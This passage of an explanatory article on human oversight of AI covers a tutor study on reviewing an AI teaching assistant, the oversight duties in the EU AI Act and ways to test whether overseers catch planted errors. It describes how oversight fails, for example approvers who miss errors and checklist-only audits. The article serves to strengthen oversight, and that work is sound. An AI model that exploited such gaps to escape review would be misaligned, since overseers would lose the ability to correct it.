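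Mitchell and colleagues also answer three objections. The first is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise. This shows that the new task is harder, but not that people can't learn it. The second objection is that better explanations and records would help. They partly accept this, but point out that tired people may not read them and that a better interface doesn't give reviewers time to rest. The third is that human supervision will become unnecessary once AI systems reliably do what their users want. They call this undemonstrated, and note that laws and company safety policies require human oversight now.

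### Eight tutors and an AI teaching assistant

*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) followed eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months as they reviewed conversations between 159 students and an AI learning assistant. Each tutor was supposed to read at least five anonymised conversations a week and write feedback on how the assistant should have behaved. The researchers attended 12 weekly meetings, held two workshops and gave the tutors four questionnaires.

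The work was manageable but dull. By the first workshop, tutors were complaining about repetitive conversations and did not know whether their feedback had any effect. In week nine the researchers made six changes, so the tutors had about three weeks to try them. Tutors could now:

- filter conversations, for example by length
- save a conversation for later
- receive comments on their feedback
- share conversations with other tutors
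- send messages to students
- see the assistant respond to their earlier feedback, after the researchers used it to rewrite the assistant's instructions.

Tutors liked the filter, which let them pick more interesting conversations, and said that sharing gave them a sense of community. In the questionnaires, all but one felt more competent at the task than before, but all but one also rated their connection to other people the same or lower. The researchers suggest that sharing made them more aware of how little contact the work involved. The study can't show which change caused what, because it had eight participants, made six changes at once and had no comparison group. The end of term may also have affected how the tutors felt.

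All eight tutors still raised doubts about their impact in the second workshop. They had good reason, because the lecturer wanted to check the quality of their feedback before using it, and it had changed the assistant only once. Someone had to commit to using the feedback regularly, and a counter showing how many comments a tutor had submitted would not have helped.

The tutors also lacked a common standard. One tutor saw a problem in one conversation and the opposite problem in another, and others found it hard to decide how the assistant should behave. Faas and colleagues point out that a screen can show tutors where they disagree, but that the teaching team has to decide how the assistant should behave.

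Imagining an attentive supervisor with a perfect screen can help separate problems with the screen from problems with the role. If that supervisor could do the job, designers should improve the screen. If the supervisor still would not know what counted as an error, or could not get one corrected, whoever defined the role has to change it. A developer answering permission prompts has the opposite problem from the tutors. The developer's rejections take effect immediately, but the developer may not notice what to reject.

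The study measured how the tutors experienced the work, not how many of the assistant's mistakes they caught. More interesting work may help people stay alert, but a tutor could enjoy choosing conversations and still pick the ones with the fewest errors.

### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

European law will require human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, which include many of those used in hiring, credit scoring and education. Most coding assistants would fall outside this category. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the current text, people assigned to oversee a high-risk system must be able to:

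- understand its relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it for unexpected behaviour
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override its output
- intervene, or bring it to a safe stop.

These abilities must be "appropriate and proportionate" to the situation. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, two competent people must also separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control.

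The duty to enable human oversight falls on organisations, not the individual overseer. The provider, which develops the system or has it developed, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer, which uses the system in its work, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A bank that buys a credit-scoring system therefore can't rely on the vendor's override button if its staff lack the authority to use it.

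Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that the law could have set out each party's duties more clearly. The law also doesn't define effective oversight, which leaves the details to technical standards and, in a dispute, to the courts.

Organisations have more time than they expected to prepare for the AI Act's high-risk rules. The rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026 (Future of Privacy Forum, *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*), but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act in July 2026. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

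### Evidence that oversight works

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways of checking whether a system meets Article 14. One is a checklist, which an auditor can use to confirm that overseers received training, that they were warned about automation bias, and that a stop button exists. Checklists are cheap, but a system can pass every item even if its overseers miss errors. Anthropic's testers had a readable command and a working way to reject it, but 86% approved it. Many firms have less to show an auditor than a completed checklist. IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, reports that teams often point to an organisational chart as proof of oversight.

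The alternative is to watch overseers at work and measure how often they notice errors, intervene and override the system correctly. Langer and colleagues warn that such studies need expertise that small firms may lack, and that results from one workplace may not apply to another. An organisation may also have to repeat the studies when its system or staff changes. To measure how well people oversee a system's fairness, researchers must first decide what counts as an error, because definitions of fairness can conflict.

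Confirming that an overseer meets even a simple standard for catching errors takes many trials. Someone who catches 90% of errors would catch 29 planted errors in a row only about 5% of the time, so a perfect score on 29 is fairly strong evidence of a catch rate above 90%. The same confidence in a rate above 99% requires a perfect score on 299. A deployer could pool results from several overseers, but a good average could hide one person who approves everything.

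The planted errors also need to resemble real ones, including in how often they appear. If they come every few minutes, people will stay more alert than they would in ordinary work, where a serious error might appear once a month. Some should come late in a shift, because the performance of Anthropic's testers declined over time. The deployer must also count wrongly rejected outputs, since anyone can catch every error by rejecting everything.

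A deployer could compare permission screens by assigning overseers to them at random and planting the same errors in each. It could also test the overseer's role by following up a sample of justified rejections and recording whether the decision changed, how long that took, and whether a manager criticised the overseer for causing a delay.
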